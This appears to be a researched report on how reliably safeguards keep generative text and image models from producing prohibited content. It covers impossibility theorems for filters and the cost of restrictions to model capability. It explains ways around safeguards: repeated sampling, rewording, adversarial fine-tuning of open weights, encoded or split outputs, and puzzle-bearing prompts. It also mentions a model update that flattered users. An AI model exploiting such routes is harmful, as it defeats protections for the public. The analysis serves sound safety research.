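# Preventing generative models from producing prohibited content: how reliable the methods are and what they cost in capability

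## How do generative models produce content, and where can it be blocked?

A generative model is a computer program that is trained on a very large collection of examples and produces new text, images, sound or video on request. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude write text, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, makes images. These models are useful because they can do many different things, but this also makes them hard to restrict. A model that can explain how a virus infects a cell can provide some of the information that a person planning to misuse a virus would want, and a model that can draw any face in any setting can draw a real person naked.

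Prohibited content is output that a law or a developer's policy forbids, such as weapons instructions or sexual images of real people made without their consent. Developers try to prevent it by training the model to refuse, by screening prompts and outputs with classifiers, and by keeping the underlying knowledge out of the model or removing it later. Classifiers are separate or attached models that score text, images or internal activations and can block a response. How well each method can work depends on how the model generates content, which differs between text and image generators.

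### Text: one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to Krishnamurthy (2026) in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. The model turns each token so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3). It then passes the vectors through many layers that mix information between positions. The resulting vector at the latest position summarises the context. The space of these internal vectors is called the model's latent space.

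From the summary vector, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). In Krishnamurthy's worked example, the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The user's prompt is the beginning of the sequence, and the loop treats it the same way as the rest of the text.

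The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step picks one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares that step to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. The dart hits the longest segment most often, but not always. Developers can lower the "temperature", which lengthens the long segments and shortens the short ones, or use truncation, which removes the shortest. Without truncation, every token keeps some positive probability, so even an unlikely output can appear if someone asks enough times.

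The generation loop does not label continuations as allowed or forbidden. Aboulalaâ makes the same point about truth, explaining that high probability means typical of the training text and that no term in the training objective refers to the world. This also applies to legality. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next. Krishnamurthy estimates that this is done over 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Any chemistry the model learns in the process is spread through the weights, so a developer has no single entry to look up and delete.

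### Images: from noise to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that most downloadable image generators descend from. It has three components. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into pixels. With a compression factor of 8 along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoiser is a network that uses these vectors to generate a new grid, which the autoencoder then expands into a picture.

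To train the denoiser, the developer takes compressed pictures with their captions, adds random noise to the pictures, and has the network estimate the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the network's estimate. To generate a picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate which part of it is noise, removes some of that noise, and repeats the cycle for tens or hundreds of steps. At every step, a mechanism called cross-attention feeds the prompt's vectors into the denoiser's layers, which steers the picture towards the description. The decoder half of the autoencoder then turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

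*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes image generation as x = M(p, z), where the model M produces an image x from a prompt p and starting noise z. The same prompt with different noise gives a different image. A classifier can screen text while it is still being generated, because text is produced in order. An image has no pixels until the decoder runs at the end, so a classifier that scores pixels has to wait until then.

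*Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) still uses this design, pairing a latent autoencoder with a diffusion network. Some commercial products take a different approach. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation embedded in the GPT-4o model, whereas the company's earlier DALL·E 3 was a separate series.

### Three kinds of prohibited content

Weapons instructions, intimate images and pirated novels all count as prohibited content, but they have little in common as engineering problems.

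Dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a weapon or write malware, is harmful because of the information itself, so a paraphrase or translation is as bad as the original. Depictions, such as intimate images or the likeness of a real person, are harmful because of what the picture shows and who is in it. With protected texts and images, such as song lyrics or a photographer's work, the harm comes from how closely the output matches a particular original.

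*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes observed information, which appears literally in the training data; latent information, which a model can derive from that data; and higher-order concepts, which are abstractions, skills and capabilities that combine a great deal of both. A protected text is observed information, so a developer can at least look for copies of it and compare outputs against it. Dangerous knowledge falls mostly in the third category. It draws on many facts, most of them harmless and wanted, and no single document contains it.

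To remove a capability, a developer has to divide knowledge into a forget domain, which should go, and a retain domain, which should stay. Drawing that boundary is the hard part. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the forget domain and biology as a closely related field to retain. Real cases may be harder to divide. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of capabilities so intertwined that it remains an open question whether filtering can limit one of them.

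Creţu and colleagues point out that an image generator can combine concepts that appeared only separately in its training pictures. Deleting every prohibited picture from the dataset is therefore not enough, which is why child-safety organisations such as Thorn recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. For intimate images of real adults, whether an image is lawful can also depend on consent, which is not visible in the picture.

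### Following one request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes most of the places where the developer of a hosted image service can stop a request for prohibited content, such as a sexual picture of a named politician.

Two of the points where developers can block content come well before a request arrives. The first is data filtering, which means leaving the relevant material out of the training data. OpenAI uses classifiers at this stage to reduce explicit and otherwise harmful material. The second comes after training, when developers can change the weights so that the model loses what it learned from the material. This is called unlearning in language models and concept erasure in image generators, and "weight-level removal" covers both as well as data filtering. Researchers use the word "unlearning" loosely, and *Position* (2026) proposes a strict test: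 the altered model should resemble one retrained from scratch without the material. Making certain outputs less likely or teaching the model to decline does not meet that test.

Refusal training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to decline prohibited requests by making refusals more probable. Krishnamurthy writes the common objective of such training as a reward for good answers minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model's probabilities. The penalty is meant to protect general ability, and it provides no incentive to erase what the model learned in pretraining. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

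The remaining places to block content are outside the generator. On OpenAI's service, a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A separate monitor then scores all text and images going in, and scores the finished picture before the user gets it. For biological misuse, OpenAI also acts on accounts, combining automated flags with human review and suspending some users who show a persistent pattern.

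How much the screens have to block varies widely by subject. OpenAI tested its GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model with prompts written to provoke violations. Of the political prompts, 90.4% still led to a harmless picture, and the safeguards blocked another 9.2%. Of the sexual prompts, only 10.4% led to a harmless picture, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. A screen would most likely block our imagined request, which might well succeed if somebody switched the screens off.

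### What survives when the weights are public

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with the weights can also switch off its safeguards. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer enforce prompt screening, output screening or account controls. It can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, since a person who runs the model on their own machine can simply leave them out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed, likewise says that limits on access, inputs and outputs depend on a provider controlling how users reach the model.

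Trained refusal is stored in the model's weights and works by default, but it is fragile because anyone who has the weights can continue the training. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training by someone who wants to restore a refused or removed behaviour. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Creţu and colleagues say that an efficient fine-tuning run for an image generator usually takes under an hour on a small graphics processor. The effects of unlearning are also stored in the weights, but Rathi and Radford judge that current methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

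Data filtering has the best prospects here because an attacker has to teach the model the missing material and cannot just uncover it. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to increase tamper resistance, which is how much adversarial fine-tuning a restriction can withstand.

Developers also cannot fix a mistake in an open-weight model by withdrawing it, because users keep the copies they have downloaded. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

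### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a safeguard reliable may be making any of three claims, and they differ a lot in strength.

An **absolute guarantee** means that a model never produces prohibited output, whatever the prompt and random draw. Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can currently establish this for an image generator, because the theory of what these models can produce is too immature for a proof, and a test would have to cover every possible prompt and starting noise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, similarly concludes that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability, because performance depends so much on the test examples and the prompt.

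A **bounded guarantee** allows rare failures. It holds if P(prohibited output | prompt) ≤ ε for every prompt, with ε stated in advance. Covering every prompt is most of the difficulty, because that includes prompts nobody has written yet.

A **measured rate** is the share of prohibited outputs in an actual test, for a stated use and adversary. In OpenAI's test, 1.09% of provocative prompts resulted in a prohibited picture reaching the user's screen. The rate for the previous version was 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI warns that the prompts do not represent ordinary traffic and that the finding applies to one fixed test set and one configuration.

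A measured failure rate is an average, so it doesn't bound how often a given prompt fails. An average of 1.09% could mean that every prompt fails about once in 92 tries, or that one prompt in 92 fails every time. In the second case, an attacker only needs to find that prompt and share it.

### Two kinds of error

A safeguard can fail by letting a prohibited output through or by blocking a permitted request or output, which is a false positive. It could avoid the first error by blocking everything, or the second by blocking nothing, so a low rate of one means little without the rate of the other. The Images 2.5 card reports rates only for prohibited pictures that got through.

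OpenAI reran thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to defeat the safeguards, and reported the results in a March 2025 addendum. With prompt and output blocking alone, 4.5% of results violated policy and the system refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals cut violations to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. The permitted requests in such a set are probably closer to violating policy than most people's, so ordinary users would likely have had a smaller share of their permitted requests refused.

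Weight-level removal can make a model worse at a permitted task without producing a refusal message, so the damage is harder to notice. The capability cost is any loss of performance on permitted tasks that a restriction causes.

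## Why does sampling make "never" hard to promise?

An absolute guarantee would require every prohibited output to have probability zero, whatever the prompt. A language model that samples from a softmax without truncation cannot meet that condition, because every token keeps a positive probability at every step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

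P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

A product of positive numbers is positive, so the model can in principle produce any text that its vocabulary can spell.

A prohibited answer can be possible but so improbable that nobody will ever see it. If each of its 100 tokens has a probability of 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But the risk depends on the total probability of all prohibited answers, and there are a great many ways to word one. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* that nobody can add up this total directly, because the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with their length and nobody has a precise description of the set. Developers have to estimate the total from samples.

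### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Developers can set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, as *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines it, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Sparsemax, which *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) presents as an alternative to softmax, gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero without a separate truncation step.

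All of these methods select tokens by likelihood, which has no fixed relation to what a policy forbids. Suppose a model starts its reply to a prohibited request with a refusal 90% of the time, a helpful opening 6% of the time, and one of many other tokens the remaining 4% of the time. Top-p with a threshold of 0.90 leaves only the refusal. A threshold of 0.95 also keeps the helpful opening, and rescaling raises its probability to 6.25%. If the user rewords the request so that the helpful opening becomes the most probable one, no truncation setting will remove it.

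Truncation also removes good text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continuing the words "My name". The model gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 discards "was" and every other sensible continuation.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can ensure that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of the language. This protects against gibberish but not against working weapons instructions, because those are also valid language.

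### No known border in the space of images

An image generator starts from random noise, in which each number can take any value, and has no list of token probabilities to edit. Even if each cell of a 64 by 64 grid could hold only two values, a single prompt would have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible starting grids, or about 10¹²³³. The usual noise distribution gives every region of the possible starting noise some probability. If a starting grid and those very close to it all lead to prohibited pictures, the model has a positive chance of producing one.

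To block those regions, a developer would have to know where they are. But the prohibition applies to the finished picture, and pictures can change gradually from permitted to prohibited. A drawn face can come to resemble a real politician in small steps, and people will disagree about which step makes it a likeness.

The starting noise also affects how closely a picture follows its prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports a test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. Each seed was used to make 480 pictures from prompts that asked for four objects of some kind. The share of pictures with the right number ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% depending on the seed. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes some starting noises that lead to pictures matching the prompt even when the program steers weakly towards it, and others that lead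 away from the prompt even under strong steering. A list of banned prompts would therefore leave out one of the factors that determine the picture.

Researchers have tried to draw a border inside the model instead. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a safe region as all points whose risk score stays below a threshold. The quality of that border depends on the score, which has to come from examples. They also argue that harmful content changes form as it moves through the network. It may be faint in the prompt's vectors, become attached to the picture in the middle layers, and mix with texture and layout near the end. Their method pushes internal vectors away from harmful directions at whichever stage looks most stable. On FLUX.1 Dev, an open-weight image generator, it reduced the share of pictures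 flagged as unsafe from 24.7% to 11.5%. That is a useful reduction, but about one picture in nine was still flagged. Attempts so far haven't found a clean border, though nobody has shown that one cannot exist.

### Pictures that no training image showed

Experiments with controlled training data show how far an image generator's ability to combine separately learned concepts goes.

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained models on faces with four of the eight possible combinations of gender, hair colour and smile (two options each), then asked for the other four. A diffusion model produced convincing faces even when the requested combination differed in two features from anything in training, while a model that predicts discrete image tokens produced badly distorted ones. Incomplete labels made the diffusion models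 they tested on simple shapes less reliable, and these typically failed at some new combinations when the researchers hid each label 10% of the time during training.

Recombining known features is easier for a model than going beyond them. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models could still draw a circle with a requested radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. How well models produced new combinations of features depended more on the variety of combinations in training than on the number of images. If this carries over to large generators, a developer who broadens the training data to make a model more useful probably also makes it better at producing unwanted combinations.

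Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on unsafe content in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, then ran 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to provoke unsafe output. Even when trained on about 8 million pictures with all flagged pictures removed, the model produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts.

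Unsafe training pictures that the filter missed seem to explain some of the remaining unsafe output, but not most of it. Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on pictures that four different classifiers had all passed, and the rate fell to 13.6%. They also looked for a direction in the prompt's vectors that carried the unsafe content and removed it, but this did not help (the rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after). They infer that the generator assembles unsafe pictures from harmless parts. This is the most likely explanation, though they reached it by elimination and did not trace any picture back to its parts. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because the figure for the filtered model ranges from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on which of the four classifiers is used.

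### How small chances add up

Suppose that one attempt at a prohibited output succeeds with probability r. It fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 1 in 10,000, this probability is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and 99% after about 46,000. At a hypothetical five seconds per picture, 46,000 attempts would take one graphics processor less than three days. Creţu and colleagues use the same formula to define a secure image generator, measuring security by the number of attempts an adversary needs. Account suspensions can limit n on a hosted service, but not when the model runs on the user's own machine.

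In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in five small open-weight language models with refusal training. They used 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks. For each request, they collected one answer with random sampling turned off and 10,000 with it on.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, no random draw | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
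|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge scored the answers, and its mistakes add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would make about 63% of requests look like failures even if the model never failed. But if the judge made mistakes equally often on all five models, the Olmo result means those mistakes could account for at most about 18% of requests on any of them, so most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B would be real failures. The figures don't apply to large commercial services, which also run classifiers around the model.

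The formula assumes one fixed r, but some requests are much easier to get through than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over probabilities with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after N attempts is then approximately

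1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent α sets how quickly the remaining requests give way. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations. An average attempt then succeeds 9.1% of the time. If every request had exactly that rate, only about 1 in 14,000 would still hold after 100 attempts. With the spread, about 26% still hold after 100 attempts and 11% after 1,000.

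So an average success rate overstates how quickly repeated attempts succeed across a whole set of requests. Ranking jailbreak methods by single attempts can also mislead. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Image generators also fail unevenly across prompts. Xue and colleagues made ten pictures for each prompt in a benchmark of risky prompts and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it. Without a defence, 24.7% of FLUX.1 Dev's pictures were unsafe, and 54.0% of prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten. If all prompts had been equally risky, that share would have been about 94%. Their own defence more than halved the rate per picture but reduced the share of prompts with at least one failure only to 38.0%. One rival defence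 lowered the rate per picture to 21.0% but raised the share of prompts that failed at least once to 57.3%. A developer who published only the rate per picture would have reported an improvement, even though a user who made ten pictures from a prompt would have been slightly more likely to get an unsafe one.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that probability drops to 5%, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a hypothetical service that makes 100 million images a day would produce about 10,000 prohibited ones.

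Emde and colleagues consider an operator that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted response a year. They put the required bound at around 10⁻⁹ per request. Ten requests a second make about 315 million a year, so by the rule of three the operator would need roughly 950 million failure-free tests, or three years of the service's own traffic, to support the claim that it meets this limit. The same ratio holds at any scale. To show by testing alone that a service will average no more than one failure in a given period, a developer needs about three times that period's traffic in failure-free tests.

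Actual test sets are much smaller than that. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put them at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest to larger numbers of queries. With 900 queries they forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples such estimates need. They sampled from a copy of the model they had made less safe, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less probable it was in the original. This let them estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

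Both methods make better use of a test set, but their results apply only to prompts that resemble it. Users who search for failures vary the wording, watch what comes back and keep what works, so their prompts aren't a random sample. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, without any attempt at an attack, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often moved by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate for one request about spreading xenophobia rose from roughly 1 in a million to 19% in its worst rewording. That cut the number of attempts a user would need for an even chance of success from about 745,000 to four.

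A trial with ordinary users can also fail to show the difference between a safer model and a less safe one. On harmless prompts, all the generators that Friedrich and colleagues trained produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, no more than the classifier's noise. On prompts written to provoke unsafe pictures, the rate was 18.3% for the model trained without flagged pictures and 29.2% for the one trained with the most.

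### Would it help to remove the randomness?

A developer can remove the random draw by having the program always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, which helps against a user who simply repeats it, as the two columns for Llama-3.1-8B in the table suggest (1.6% against 74.0%).

But the greedy column contains no zeros. Without random sampling, each prompt either always fails or never does, and the uncertainty is about which prompts fail. The formula for repeated attempts still applies to a user who tries fresh prompts at random, but r is now the share of prompts that fail. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can check them all. Greedy testing can also hide risk, because a prompt that would often produce a harmful answer under sampling may pass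 a greedy test just as one that almost never would. Angell and colleagues note that greedy answers would not have revealed many of the shifts they found between rewordings.

For images, the equivalent step is to fix the starting noise, so that each prompt yields one picture. Users of a hosted service could then no longer ask for another version, but they could still change the prompt. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the noise themselves. For language models, removing the random sampling may not make the output repeatable, since Feng and colleagues describe deployed models as inherently non-deterministic. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, promising "never" would require a proof covering prompts that nobody has tried, and impossibility theorems rule out such a proof for some kinds of filter.

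## What has been proved about filters, and which guarantees are possible?

In the theorems about filters, a filter is any program that reads a prompt or an output and passes or blocks it, such as a classifier or a list of banned words. Most of the negative results concern filters that must block every prohibited output with no false positives.

### Rules that no program can check

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

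Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to language models. A developer may want to stop a model from writing malware, but no filter can judge every program correctly by its behaviour, because such a filter would also solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. For any program A, one can write a new program that runs A silently and then, if A stops, does something forbidden. The new program is harmful exactly when A stops, so a perfect filter could be used to determine whether any given program stops.

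Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, turned this into an exact condition. They treat a policy as a fixed set B of forbidden texts and call a filter exact if it blocks everything in B and passes everything else. For a model that can emit every finite text, they prove:

an exact filter exists ⇔ B is decidable

If B is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the filter. Conversely, suppose an exact filter exists. Given any text, a program can search through prompts and random draws until it finds a pair that makes the model write that text. The search always ends because the model can produce any text. Running the filter on that pair gives the right verdict, so this procedure decides B.

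Any filter for an undecidable policy, even one that is itself a language model, must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a developer could list those texts as exceptions and obtain an exact filter, which cannot exist for an undecidable policy. A filter that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

It is less clear which real policies are undecidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on exactly the false sentences of arithmetic is not. A ban on weapons instructions is hard to classify because nobody has defined exactly which texts it covers. Amer and colleagues come closest to such a definition by imagining a reader who carries out any encoded instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. The set of messages that lead this reader to a harmful act is undecidable. No human reader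 is like this, and Amer and colleagues say their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

Real models also stop at a length limit, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. A table could in principle list the right verdict for each, so the theorem no longer applies, as Glukhov and colleagues also concede. In practice nobody could fill in such a table. Amer and colleagues add that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can work out the right filter from the length limit alone. But their result doesn't show that a particular system with bounded outputs lacks an exact filter, or that the filter would need a lot of computation.

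A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still err rarely, because infinitely many texts can have a tiny total probability. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy, any fixed distribution of outputs and any δ > 0, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. A finite collection of texts accounts for nearly all of the probability, so the filter can pass the permitted texts in that collection and block everything else. This proves that such a filter exists but doesn't provide a way to build it, since the builder would have to know which texts in the collection are permitted.

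A low average error also gives little protection against an adversary, who picks outputs that the filter gets wrong. Suppose a share α of uses is hostile, each hostile use gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, whatever the average error. If one use in 10,000 is hostile and 5% of hostile uses succeed, a service with 100 million uses a day would let through about 500 forbidden outputs a day.

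### Blocking actions instead of judging text

When a model controls other software, a developer can avoid some of this difficulty by using what Amer and colleagues call a monitor, which checks what the program does as it runs. If the developer can list the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor can see and stop every action, it only has to check each action against the list before allowing it. It then prevents every harmful action without stopping any harmless program. No filter that reads the program's text before it runs can do this in general.

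This works well for rules such as "never send a payment" or "never delete a file". It helps much less with prohibited content, where the harmful event is usually delivering the output. A monitor that decides whether to deliver a text must classify that text, and Amer and colleagues prove that it faces the same limit as any other filter. An image service can control who makes pictures and how many, but it still has to judge whether a given picture is an unlawful likeness.

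### Meaning survives encoding and splitting

Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that holds for outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer at the user's request. They also assume that a transformed text is as forbidden as the original if the reader knows how to reverse the transformation, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the reader can reverse. They conclude that the set P of permitted texts of up to n tokens satisfies

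P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

where Σⁿ is their notation for all such texts. The filter must block everything or allow everything.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some texts are permitted and others forbidden, and that equal numbers of each are matched in pairs. Replacing each text with its partner is a reversible transformation, so a permitted text that reaches the filter could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. If the reader can reverse the transformation, the permitted text should have been forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted.

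The weak point is that the pairing can match any text with any other. If a decoder turns a particular shopping list into weapons instructions only because it already contains them, its user learns nothing from the shopping list. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a practical attacker would need a transformation they could use without knowing the answer in advance, and they point to encryption. They also noted in 2023 that language models alone made too many errors to meet the assumption reliably, though a model connected to a code interpreter could.

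A developer could respond by blocking everything the filter cannot read, though this would cause some false positives. Such a rule would not stop a message hidden inside an ordinary-looking text or picture. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that inspecting the output alone cannot reveal some such messages.

Even an exact filter can fail if it checks each output separately. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them into prohibited content. The user needs to know how the parts fit together, but the model may be able to supply that too. Restricting the model to a list of approved outputs would prevent much of this but would make the model far less useful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend the tools of computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring,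 which reduce risk but are not guaranteed to eliminate it.

### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, where the main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

One kind of puzzle asks the solver to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver who lacks the primes has to do the squarings one after another, but the puzzle's maker can use the primes to take a shortcut. For example, let N = 7 × 11 = 77 and square the number 2 ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker can skip these steps because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat when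 the exponent grows by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings give the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 4 after division by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In real puzzles the solver faces an enormous number of squarings, while the maker's shortcut still takes little computation.

Ball and colleagues start with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. Writing a prompt involves many random choices between suitable words, and they show how a puzzle can take the place of those random choices. The prompt still reads like an innocent one. They then construct a model that recovers the choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle, and finds a harmful instruction inside. A filter F that runs significantly faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time. In simplified notation, its chance of blocking is therefore almost the same for both kinds of prompt:

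P(F blocks an innocent prompt) ≈ P(F blocks a harmful prompt)

If such a filter passes 99% of the innocent prompts, it also passes about 99% of the harmful ones. Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't solve this problem in general, since Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that are allowed to make limited edits.

Stronger results hold for models that cooperate with an attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even if it runs longer than the model. A public-key version holds even when the filter knows the public key. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

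The theorem proves that such a model exists, but this is not direct evidence about the filters on any commercial service. An obvious objection is that nobody would build such a model. Ball and colleagues admit that theirs is contrived but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed theoretical until thieves used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce anything like their model.

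A developer could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that the developer might then just as well deploy the filter's model, and would still have to make sure the filter is safe. Their theorem rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every possible model without access to the model's weights and architecture during use. It does not cover classifiers that can read the model's internal activations.

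Ball and colleagues prove that any model M has a counterpart M′, with a similar running time, whose outputs no efficient output filter can distinguish from M's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. Yet the outputs of M′ are harmful by a measure that the filter cannot use. This result depends heavily on the harm being difficult to judge, as it might be for the long-term effects of a business plan. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Most prohibited pictures are probably closer to this easy case, apart from questions such as consent.

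### When an attacker looks like a legitimate user

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) argues that such safeguards would be unreliable even with unlimited computing power, because they have to decide before anyone uses the answer. For example, the same text analyzing a software flaw can help both the company that ordered it and an intruder.

For a given task, the model has a finite menu of possible answers, including a refusal. Each answer a has a value u_B(a) to a legitimate user and a value u_M(a) to an attacker, both between 0 and 1. The developer wants the legitimate user to receive a value of at least q on average. The least help that an attacker must then receive, if both get answers from the same random mix μ, is

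Γ(q) = min Σ μ(a) · u_M(a), over all μ with Σ μ(a) · u_B(a) ≥ q

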